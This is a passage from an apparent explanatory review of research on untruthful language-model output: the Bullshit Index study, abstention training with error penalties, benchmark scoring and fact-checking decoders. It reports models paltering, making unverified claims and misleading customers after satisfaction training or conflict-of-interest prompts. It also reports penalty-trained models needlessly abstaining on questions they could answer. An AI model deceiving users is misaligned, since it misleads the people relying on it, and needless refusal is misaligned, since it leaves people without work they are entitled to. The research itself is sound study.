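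Instructing models to reason step by step before replying increased empty rhetoric and paltering, by 20.9 and 11.5 points respectively for GPT-4o-mini. Most models used fewer weasel words. Results for unverified claims were mixed, with a rise of 16.4 points for Claude and declines for Gemini and Llama. Step-by-step reasoning often helps with tasks that have a correct answer, such as arithmetic. Many of these prompts asked the model to sell something, and it may have used the extra reasoning to sell better.

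A second change to the prompt gave the assistant a conflict of interest by asking it to serve both the user and an institution with commercial goals. All four kinds of bullshit became more common, and unverified claims rose by 26.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7 for Claude. Some models also produced more bullshit when the researchers added a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to questions of political opinion. For example, the share of Llama-3.3-70b's replies that contained paltering rose from zero to 19%.

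The Bullshit Index barely changed in these tests. It was 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o with the ordinary prompts, and between 0.955 and 0.958 with either change. Taken at face value, these scores mean that both models were almost completely indifferent to the truth. But the researchers used only scenarios in which the product had a known flaw, and counted the assistant as making a claim if it disclosed the flaw. If a model is nearly certain of every flaw, its beliefs hardly vary, so its claims have little to correlate with.

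Suppose a model gives 50 flaws a probability of 0.98 and another 50 a probability of 0.96, and tells users about 45 of each. It has disclosed 90% of the flaws, yet its index is 1. Liang and colleagues mention that scores so close to the maximum may hide differences between prompts, but the lack of variation also makes the scores unreliable as evidence of indifference. They also list a correlation of −0.48 beside the index of 0.952, although their formula would give 0.52 for that correlation. A decimal point was probably misplaced.

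### Beliefs, judges and agents

The index is reliable only if it measures belief accurately. Liang and colleagues ask the model whether a statement is true and use the probability of the first token in its answer. They acknowledge that this may not fully capture the model's uncertainty. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) makes the more basic point that a token's probability measures only how likely the token is in its context, and that philosophers dispute whether this amounts to belief.

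The objection is weaker for Marketplace than for most tests, because the model only has to read the product data in the prompt. But when the data has no entry for a feature, the belief question allows only "yes" or "no", so even a model that correctly represents the feature as unknown has to pick one.

A model judge assigns the labels for the four kinds of bullshit, and people find these judgments hard too. In a check with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each of 30 replies for each kind. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the majority 90% of the time for unverified claims and 70% for paltering and empty rhetoric. When at least 80% of the participants agreed, the judge always gave the same answer as they did.

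The participants saw only the question and the reply, which makes paltering especially hard to spot because readers have to know what the reply leaves out. The judge's instructions define paltering as an intentional omission, although intentions aren't visible in a transcript. In a second check, 300 people agreed with the judge's reasoning 89% to 96% of the time after reading it. Liang and colleagues concede that the reasoning probably influenced their answers. The judge, o3-mini, was also one of the models tested, so it sometimes judged its own replies.

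Writers also disagree about whether a language model can bullshit at all. Liang and colleagues treat models as agents with an "effective belief" and an "effective intent", which they infer from how a model represents the facts and which outcomes it prioritizes. They contrast this with an essay by Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, who attribute the relevant intent to a model's designers. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* describes an article that says accusing models of bullshitting is a category error, because models aren't agents.

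DeVilling takes a middle position. He denies that models have beliefs or intentions, but counts an assertion as bullshit if it is governed by the impression it makes on the audience instead of by the evidence, so there can be "bullshit without bullshitter". Whoever is right about this, the Marketplace results show that a model often gave a customer a different answer from the one it gave when the researchers asked it directly, and that the gap widened with training.

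### Results on newer models

No independent replication of the Bullshit Index appears to have been published, and Liang and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence on newer models comes from BullshitBench, which measures how often a model objects to nonsensical questions. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results for 88 models and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected the nonsense 91% of the time, Qwen 3.5 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 13%. GPT-4o-mini, which Liang and colleagues also tested, did so 2% of the time.

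According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. The habit is therefore neither universal nor fixed. But BullshitBench measures something different from the index. A model may answer a nonsense question by mistake, because it doesn't recognize the nonsense, or it may recognize the nonsense and answer anyway. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the same model directly whether the question makes sense.

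### A meter for ChatGPT's style

In *The BS-Meter*, first released as *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) tried to detect bullshit from the text alone. "Language-game" is Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a use of language together with the activity it belongs to, such as giving orders or telling jokes.

The researchers collected 1,000 articles from the journal *Nature*. They gave ChatGPT each article's title and the journal's instructions to authors, and asked it to write the article. Since ChatGPT didn't have the findings, it had to write about something it knew nothing about, a situation Frankfurt associates with bullshit. The articles it wrote included invented data. The researchers then trained two classifiers to tell the real articles from the imitations, one using word frequencies and the other using the contexts in which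 words appear, and neither made any errors. Averaging their outputs gives a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means that a text resembles both groups equally.

They then scored texts that neither scientists nor, as far as they knew, ChatGPT had written:

| Texts | Average score |
|---|---|
| 45 British party manifestos, 1945–2005 | 49.4 |
| 45 transcripts of everyday speech | 9.4 |
| 50 texts linked to "bullshit jobs" | 52.5 |
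| 50 texts linked to other jobs | 28.9 |

"Bullshit jobs" is the anthropologist David Graeber's term for jobs so pointless that even the people doing them can't justify them. The researchers chose texts such as corporate mission statements to represent these jobs, and texts such as appliance repair instructions as a contrast. A team of students later reproduced the results with their own classifier.

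In the first comparison, the manifestos scored 49.4, almost exactly halfway between ChatGPT and *Nature*. That doesn't support Trevisan and colleagues' summary that politicians talk like ChatGPT. The manifestos do resemble ChatGPT's imitations much more than everyday speech does, but that is a weaker claim.

The meter also doesn't measure whether a text is true or whether its writer cared. ChatGPT wrote all the imitations and scientists wrote all the real articles, so a classifier could succeed by learning ChatGPT's style. An accurate summary in that style might score high, while a fraudulent paper in the style of *Nature* might score low. A better test would include accurate articles that ChatGPT wrote from real data and fabricated ones that people wrote. The researchers accept that their detector picks up language patterns whose meaning is uncertain.

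### Whether indifference is built in

Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, the kind that needs no intention to mislead, and they mean the argument to apply however well the model performs. If indifference is only the absence of a caring attitude, no correlation between a model's claims and its beliefs can refute the argument, but a railway departure board is also indifferent in that sense. If indifference means that a system's claims don't depend on how it represents the facts, it comes in degrees that researchers can measure.

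In that second sense, Llama-3-8b was far from indifferent before its training as a shop assistant and much closer to indifferent afterward. It worked by predicting tokens in both cases, so predicting tokens doesn't by itself determine how indifferent a model is. The results with conflicts of interest suggest that a company can also make an assistant more misleading just by changing its instructions.

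DeVilling blames preference training, while Trevisan and colleagues blame the whole set of methods that turn a language model into a chatbot. They allow that other methods could bring out other uses of language. The Marketplace experiment partly supports both accounts, because it shows that rewarding satisfaction can make things worse, but it doesn't show that every form of preference training would. On the website for *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the researchers trace part of the problem to evaluators having to guess how things will turn out when they rate a reply. A customer may be happy with an oven until she opens the box and finds it lacks the button she asked for. The researchers propose simulating the outcome before collecting the rating.

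## Training models to answer truthfully or abstain

Rewarding a model for pleasing people can make it less truthful, so developers have looked for ways to reward accuracy instead. This is fairly simple when the model can answer the question, but harder when it can't. Training then has to reward "I don't know" over a guess without teaching the model to say it even when it can answer.

### Labeled text and ranked answers

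One idea is to mark statements in the training text as true or false, train the model on the marked text, and then have it generate text only after the "true" mark. In the example about cracking knuckles, 40% of the answers are correct and 60% repeat the myth. If labelers judge 95% of each kind correctly, then out of every 100 answers they mark 38 correct ones and 3 myths as true. A perfectly trained model would give the correct answer 38 times in 41 after the "true" mark, or 93% of the time. Labels also supply negative examples, which pretraining text mostly lacks.

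This assumes that the labelers know the answer. If most of them believe the myth, the model learns from the mark to repeat it. People can also check only a tiny part of the pretraining text. The mark doesn't help with a birthday that the text never gives, because true statements about birthdays nearly always contain a date, so a model that continues from the "true" mark will still produce one.

Factuality tuning starts with a pretrained model. The model writes several answers to the same question, a person or program ranks them by factual accuracy, and further training makes the higher-ranked ones more likely. Katherine Tian and others proposed a version of this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. The results depend heavily on how the ranking treats omissions. Suppose one biography makes ten claims, eight of them correct, and another makes five, all correct. Ranking by the share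 of correct claims favors the shorter biography, while ranking by their number favors the longer one, despite its two errors. The ranking can also only compare answers the model wrote, so if ten attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday produce ten wrong dates, training should not make any of them more likely.

Training on correct answers can even increase errors. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to reproduce the correct answers to factual questions from the CRAG dataset. When the model answered new questions from memory, this training raised its share of wrong answers from 44.5% to 71.1% and lowered its share of correct answers from 40.1% to 28.9%. The model had abstained on about 15% of the questions before the training and never abstained afterwards. The likely cause, as in the work by Gekhman and others, is that the training answers contained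 facts new to the model.

### How a penalty sets a threshold

A grader can make abstaining worthwhile by taking off points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, giving that answer earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

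This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer when its confidence is above $t$ and abstain when it is below.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state this rule in the instructions for each question. The first version of their paper misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. Some exams for humans already deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. On a question with four options, a penalty of 1/3 point makes random guessing worth zero on average.

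Ideally, the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does, which is greater for a drug dose than for a film's release date. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They argue that a somewhat arbitrary confidence threshold is good enough if the instructions state it. One model can then do best at every threshold by answering when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise. They call this *behavioral calibration*. An auditor can test for it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

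The experiments described below use the same rule in different notation. Some researchers write the penalty as λ, which gives a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). Others fix the penalty at 1 and give $r$ points for abstaining. Answering then scores $2p - 1$ on average, which is more than abstaining scores only when $p$ is above $(1 + r)/2$.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The easiest way to use the rule would be to state it in the prompts given to existing models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tried this with 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Its prompts allowed "I don't know", gave the penalty for an error as 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and instructed the model to maximize its expected score. A control prompt allowed abstention but mentioned no penalty.

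When a wrong answer loses 100 points, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 99% confident. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models abstained, with or without a penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. With the 100-point penalty, a model with a 6% error rate would average about −5 points per question, compared with 0 for one that always abstained. The models also very rarely abstained on school mathematics problems. On one problem, DeepSeek-V3 worked out that abstaining was the safest choice and drafted "I don't know", but then gave a wrong number.

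The penalty had more effect on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them without a penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100. For DeepSeek's chat model, the rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Given these results, Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that instructions can't override training that rewards any answer over none is a little too strong. The test also doesn't show whether a model ignores the penalty or takes it into account but is wrongly certain of its answers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond better.

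### Rewarding abstention during training

TruthRL, which first appeared in September 2025, penalizes wrong answers in the training reward. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being correct. For each question, the model writes a group of responses. Training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

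Suppose a group contains two abstentions and two errors. The average score is −0.5, so abstaining scores above average and the training encourages it. If the group has two correct answers, one abstention and one error, the average is 0.25, so the training discourages both the abstention and the error. The model learns to abstain on questions where its wrong answers outnumber its right ones. A simpler reward that gave −1 to everything except a correct answer would give all four responses in the first group the same score, so the model would learn nothing from them.

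Wei and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Llama 3.1 8B. Here the model had retrieved documents to consult when it answered the CRAG questions:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Copying correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| The same, with "I don't know" for questions it always failed | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
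| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with training that rewarded only correct answers, TruthRL lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. When the model had to answer from memory, TruthRL cut the share of wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, and the share of correct answers barely changed.

The training also carried over to other kinds of question. On school mathematics problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and correct ones rose slightly. The untrained model could solve 83% of these problems, but the model that had learned "I don't know" by copying examples solved only 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. It had apparently learned to produce the phrase without learning when it was appropriate.

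Training on ranked pairs of answers, as in factuality tuning, worked less well than TruthRL. Wei and colleagues score each model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of correct ones. Training on a fixed set of pairs brought the score to 6.8, compared with 37.2 for TruthRL. Collecting new pairs after each round of training raised it to 28.0 by the third round, but it fell to 19.0 in the fourth. TruthRL grades new responses throughout training, so its training signal reflects what the model can currently answer.

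They also varied the reward for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward works best. But their score, like that reward, counts an abstention as zero, which favors the model trained with it. If each abstention earned half a point, the model in the bottom row would lead about 51.5 to 49.2. If each lost half a point, the model trained with the neutral reward would still lead. The results therefore support choosing a reward that matches how much an abstention is worth to the people using the model, which may not be zero.

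### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty instead, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, on hard competition mathematics. Each copy had its own penalty, and they tested all of them on the same 2,538 problems:

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
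| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed almost half of the errors and reduced correct answers by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced errors by only another 3.5 points and correct answers by nearly 25 points.

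High penalties can also make training unstable. On logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps. By step 300 this had fallen to about 10%, while the model still abstained on nearly all the hard ones. The model had kept its ability to solve easy puzzles but needed more training to learn which puzzles to attempt. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

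Behavioral calibration requires a single model that adjusts to whatever threshold the prompt states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one on the mathematics problems by varying the penalty stated in each prompt from 0 to 10. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across that range, compared with 34 points for the separately trained copies. The model mostly behaved as if the penalty were always the average, 3.6, a strategy that can still do fairly well.

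A program can also combine the copies by giving each problem to the one trained with the highest penalty, then to the next if that copy abstains, and so on down to the copy trained without a penalty. This answered 90.0% of the problems correctly, with an average of only 1.58 attempts per problem. But it also got 10.0% wrong, so most of the errors that the penalties had removed came back. Leaving out the last copy gave 88.5% correct and 6.9% wrong, about the same as using the copy with a penalty of 1 alone. Combining the copies therefore raises accuracy with few extra attempts, but it does little to prevent false answers.

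### The same reward on different models

In January 2026, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, reported a similar experiment with a fixed penalty of 1 and a varying reward for abstaining. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, on questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option:

| Model | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
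|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | No training | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| | −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| | 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen | No training | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| | −0.5 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| | 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| | 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

A reward of zero for abstaining worked well for Wei and colleagues, but it made Granite refuse most of the questions. At that reward, answering is better than refusing only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct, and before training Granite got only about 48% of the questions it attempted right. If it couldn't tell which questions it knew, refusing them all was therefore a better policy than answering them all. It did learn to tell them apart a little, since about 71% of the answers it still gave were correct.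 A reward of 0.3 raises the threshold to 65%, and with that reward Granite stopped answering altogether.

Mohamadi and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a small Qwen model on medical questions. With a penalty of 5, the model answered only about 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6% of them. A developer therefore needs to know how accurate a model is before choosing a penalty, because a penalty that suits one model can make another abstain on almost every question.

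Jha and colleagues' figures for Qwen don't support their conclusion that abstention rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 consistently reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. Compared with the untrained model given the same option to abstain, a reward of −0.25 increased wrong answers and a neutral reward left them about the same. Only a reward of 0.3 clearly reduced them, and it also lowered correct answers by 17 points. The test set for the trained models had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance.

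Their attempt on open-ended mathematics problems failed for another reason. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already produces, and the untrained Granite model abstained on only 0.03% of these problems even when the prompt allowed it. After training, Granite solved more of the problems but never abstained.

To get around this, Jha and colleagues first trained Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone had got more wrong (34%) but had also solved far more (66%). When they instead used "I don't know" only for problems the original model had got wrong, the trained model solved just 21%. They suspect that "I don't know" had become too common in the examples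 for reinforcement learning to undo their effect.

### Where current models stand

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test that takes off points for errors. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no search tool, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then sorts the responses into correct ($c$), partly correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). Three figures summarize the result:

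$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. The index subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

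When the test was new, the best model was Claude 4.1 Opus, with an index of 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. The current version is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), launched in October. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models have improved a lot in less than a year, though the scores don't show which training methods were responsible.

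Two models can have similar scores and very different habits of guessing. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Since its index is 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%. For its index to be 54, it must have answered about 59% correctly and just under 5% incorrectly. The table compares them with an invented model that answers 46 questions in 100 correctly and declines the rest:

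| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 | about 2 |
| Invented cautious model | 46% | 0% | 0% | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 | about 45 |

Fable and the invented model have the same index, but Fable is better for someone who can check answers quickly, because it gets 22 more questions in 100 right. The invented model is better for someone who has to rely on the answers, because Fable would mislead them on about 22 questions in 100 and the invented model on none. If each error loses 3 points, as at a threshold of 75%, Fable's advantage in knowledge almost disappears.

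The hallucination rate is just as easy to misread by itself. It leaves out the questions a model got right, so Fable's rate doesn't mean that 69% of its answers are false. A model can also easily get a low rate by refusing to answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its index isn't among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this index would have put it fourth in their original ranking.

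### Needless refusals, confident errors and faulty graders

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether penalties make models refuse questions they could have answered. They gave the mathematics problems that the penalized copies usually refused to the copy they had trained without a penalty. It got 34% of its attempts right on the 154 problems that the copy with a penalty of 1 usually refused, and 75% right on the 878 that the copy with a penalty of 10 usually refused.

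When the threshold is 91%, a model should abstain on a problem it has a 75% chance of solving. But an average success rate of 75% can include some problems that the model would almost always solve. In the puzzle experiment, the unpenalized model solved one puzzle every time, while the copy with a penalty of 10 abstained on 72% of its attempts at that puzzle. In one of those attempts, the copy followed the same reasoning as the unpenalized model and gave up just before the solution.

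This training also changes what "I don't know" means, because it rewards a model for producing the phrase whenever an answer is too risky, even if the model has a good idea of the answer. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, the model's stated reason was time or effort, such as the puzzle taking too long. "I don't know" from such a model is a useful sign that it estimated it would lose points by answering, but doesn't show that it had no answer.

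Penalties also leave confident errors in place. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and nothing in the model distinguishes those 95 from the other 5. If a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −9, answering all 100 scores 95 − 45 = 50 points, so the model does best by answering every question. Abstaining would score higher only if the penalty were above 19, and the model would then withhold 95 correct answers to avoid 5 wrong ones. Training can replace errors with abstentions without losing correct answers only if something in the model distinguishes the questions it gets wrong from those it gets right.

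Filtering answers by a model's stated confidence has the same limit. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model to give a confidence level with each mathematics answer, then discarded answers below a threshold. At a threshold of 91%, the remaining answers were wrong on 2.6% of all questions but correct on only 42.7%. Reinforced Hesitation had a similar error rate (2.8%) and got 62.9% correct. The model gave some wrong answers high confidence and many correct ones lower confidence, so no threshold could separate them cleanly.

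Finally, this training depends on an accurate grader. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to grade answers. When they replaced it with a simple set of rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. They attribute this to the rules failing to recognize partly correct answers and subtler errors. A grader that rejects correct answers because of their wording could easily have this effect. If a model is right 80% of the time but the grader rejects 40% of its correct answers, only 48% of its answers are marked correct. This is below the 50% threshold, so the training teaches the model to abstain on questions it can answer.

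Even mathematics answers can be hard to grade. Mohamadi and colleagues found that, depending on the penalty, 10% to 21% of the answers they had counted as wrong differed from the answer key only in notation. A grader can also mark a false answer correct if the key contains a common misconception, and a higher penalty then makes the model more reluctant to contradict that misconception.

These experiments use questions with short answers that can be checked against an answer key. A biography, by contrast, may make 20 claims, and Kalai and colleagues' basic framework counts the whole biography as an error if any of them is false. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are true is only 67%. With a confidence threshold of 75%, a model should refuse to write the biography, even though on average more than 19 of the claims would be true.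 Kalai and colleagues suggest that degrees of error would be more natural for such requests. Rewarding each claim separately would let the model leave out the doubtful ones and keep the rest, but the grader would have to check every claim.

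## Allowing only statements that a checker accepts

A program can check the claims in a language model's answer as the model produces them and withhold any that fail. If it can check every claim, the developer doesn't have to rely on training to make the model more truthful. The checker can be a database, a comparison with a cited source or a program that verifies proofs. How well this works depends on how often the checker is right and on what happens to claims it can't check.

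### Removing tokens before the model picks one

Restricted decoding applies the check at every token:

1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The checker removes every token that would lead to a statement it doesn't accept.
3. The program divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The program picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If no token remains, it stops or answers "I don't know".

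Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5, "Canberra" 0.4 and "Melbourne" 0.1. With greedy decoding, the model would always answer Sydney. But the checker's database lists Canberra as the only capital, so the checker removes the other two names. Canberra's probability becomes 0.4/0.4, or 1, so the model always answers Canberra, which is correct.

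Now suppose the text is "Before it moved to Canberra, the Australian Parliament met in", and the database has no entry about this. The model gives "Melbourne", the correct answer, a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4. A strict checker accepts only what its database contains, while a lenient one rejects only what its database contradicts:

| Question | Model alone | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
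|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney 50%, Canberra 40%, Melbourne 10% | Canberra 100% | Canberra 100% |
| Earlier seat of Parliament | Melbourne 60%, Sydney 40% | "I don't know" | Melbourne 60%, Sydney 40% |

The strict checker blocks a correct answer to the question about Parliament, and the lenient one would allow a false answer. Adding the missing fact to the database would solve this case, but no database contains everything people ask about.

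The checker also has to judge tokens before the claim is complete. "The capital of Australia is Melbourne" is false, but the model could continue it as "The capital of Australia is Melbourne's successor as the seat of Parliament", which is true. A checker that removes "Melbourne" rules out this true sentence. If it keeps "Melbourne", it has to make sure the model doesn't stop there. It can't remove every token that a falsehood could follow, because that would remove all of them.

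### What the theorems assume

Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Truth-Aware Decoding*, work out what restricted decoding can guarantee. They call a checker sound if adding a token it approves to text that agrees with its knowledge base always produces text that also agrees with it. A checker is complete if it approves every truthful continuation. Their main theorems make different assumptions:

| Assumption about the checker | Conclusion |
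|---|---|
| Sound | Everything the program writes passes the checker at every step |
| Sound and complete | At the first token where the output differs from some other truthful text, the output up to that point is at least as probable |
| Not complete | The program can't produce some truthful text |

The theorem about sound checkers follows almost directly from the definition, because the program never adds a token that the checker rejects. The theorem is also about agreement with a knowledge base, which is different from truth. If the knowledge base listed Sydney as the capital of Australia, a sound checker would accept Sydney and reject Canberra.

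The theorem about sound and complete checkers doesn't guarantee that the program finds the most probable true answer. Suppose two tokens can begin a true answer. The model gives the first a probability of 0.6, but the only true continuation from it has a probability of 0.1. The model gives the second a probability of 0.4, and a true continuation from it has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first token and produces a true answer with a probability of 0.06, although another true answer has a probability of 0.36. The answer it produces may read oddly, because the model would rarely have written it without the checker.

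Alpay and Alakkad warn that a gap in the checker's coverage can let through text that contradicts the knowledge base. But the theorem they give there is about a checker blocking something true, as the strict checker did with Melbourne.

They also recommend monitoring the "safe mass", which is the total probability of the tokens that the checker accepts. It is 0.4 for the capital of Australia. If it falls below a chosen threshold, the program looks for more documents, and it abstains if these don't help. A low safe mass can mean that the model is about to write something false, or that the checker has too little information. With the strict checker, the question about Parliament has a safe mass of zero even though the model's most probable answer is right.

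Alpay and Alakkad base their accuracy figures on a worked example, not an experiment, and name no model or set of questions. In the example, an ordinary model answers 720 of 1,000 prompts correctly and a restricted one answers 890 correctly. The restricted model's other 110 answers are wrong, so the imagined checker must have errors or gaps.

Checking every token in the vocabulary at each step can be slow. By one estimate, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 40 microseconds per check, an answer of 128 tokens would take 256 seconds. Skipping most of the unsuitable tokens and checking the rest in batches would cut this to about 8 seconds.

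### Checking finished claims against a graph

A simpler design lets the model finish its answer and then checks the claims in it. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) describes such a system, built for questions about rivers in the United States. Its knowledge graph holds 118,047 facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a river, "has tributary" and another river. Most come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia.

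The program first retrieves the part of the graph that concerns the question and gives it to the model. After the model answers, the program splits the answer into claims of the same three-part form and looks up each one in the graph. It also applies general rules, for instance that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If any claim is missing from the graph or breaks a rule, the program replaces the entire answer with "I don't know".

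Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, answered 50.1% of the river questions correctly without help and 89.5% with retrieved passages to read. With the graph and the check, it answered 89.1% correctly. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that the checked system never gave a false answer to a question whose answer wasn't in the graph. Results were almost identical on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another.

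If the checked system gave no false answers, the remaining 11% must have been abstentions. In that case, the check replaced nearly all the errors that remain after retrieval with "I don't know" and lost almost no correct answers. The comparison is rough, though, because the two systems answered different numbers of questions and the researchers ran each test only once.

The absence of false answers also follows largely from the design. The test counts false answers to questions that the graph can't answer, and the program blocks any claim that isn't in the graph. A false answer could get through if the program misread a claim, but Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that they assumed perfect claim extraction in the evaluation. They also report that the program rejected only half of the claims that broke its logical rules.

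A bigger concern is that a language model filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, including some missing river measurements. If the model invented a river's length, the program would accept that length and reject the correct one. *Stemming Hallucination* acknowledges this circularity and recommends testing the method on data that people have verified.

The system has other limits that would matter in ordinary use. It checks facts one at a time, so it can't confirm a conclusion that depends on several of them. It also can't determine which Colorado River a user means, and it doesn't handle facts that change over time.

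Ackermann and Emanuilov call the oracle "necessary and sufficient" for preventing hallucinations where knowledge is structured. It is sufficient only if the graph is correct and complete for the questions people ask and the program reads every claim correctly. They also concede that other designs might work, so it isn't necessary. A later paper about the same system, *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), lists two functions for the oracle, forcing abstention and determining whether a factual claim is true. The oracle can determine only whether a claim is in its graph and obeys its rules.

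### Deleting doubtful claims

Most subjects have no complete graph of facts. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) offers a guarantee that doesn't need one but allows a chosen rate of error.

In their experiments, GPT-4 writes an answer, and further prompts split it into separate claims and score each one. One scoring method that works well is to have GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and count how many contain the claim. The program deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, and GPT-4 combines the rest into a shorter answer.

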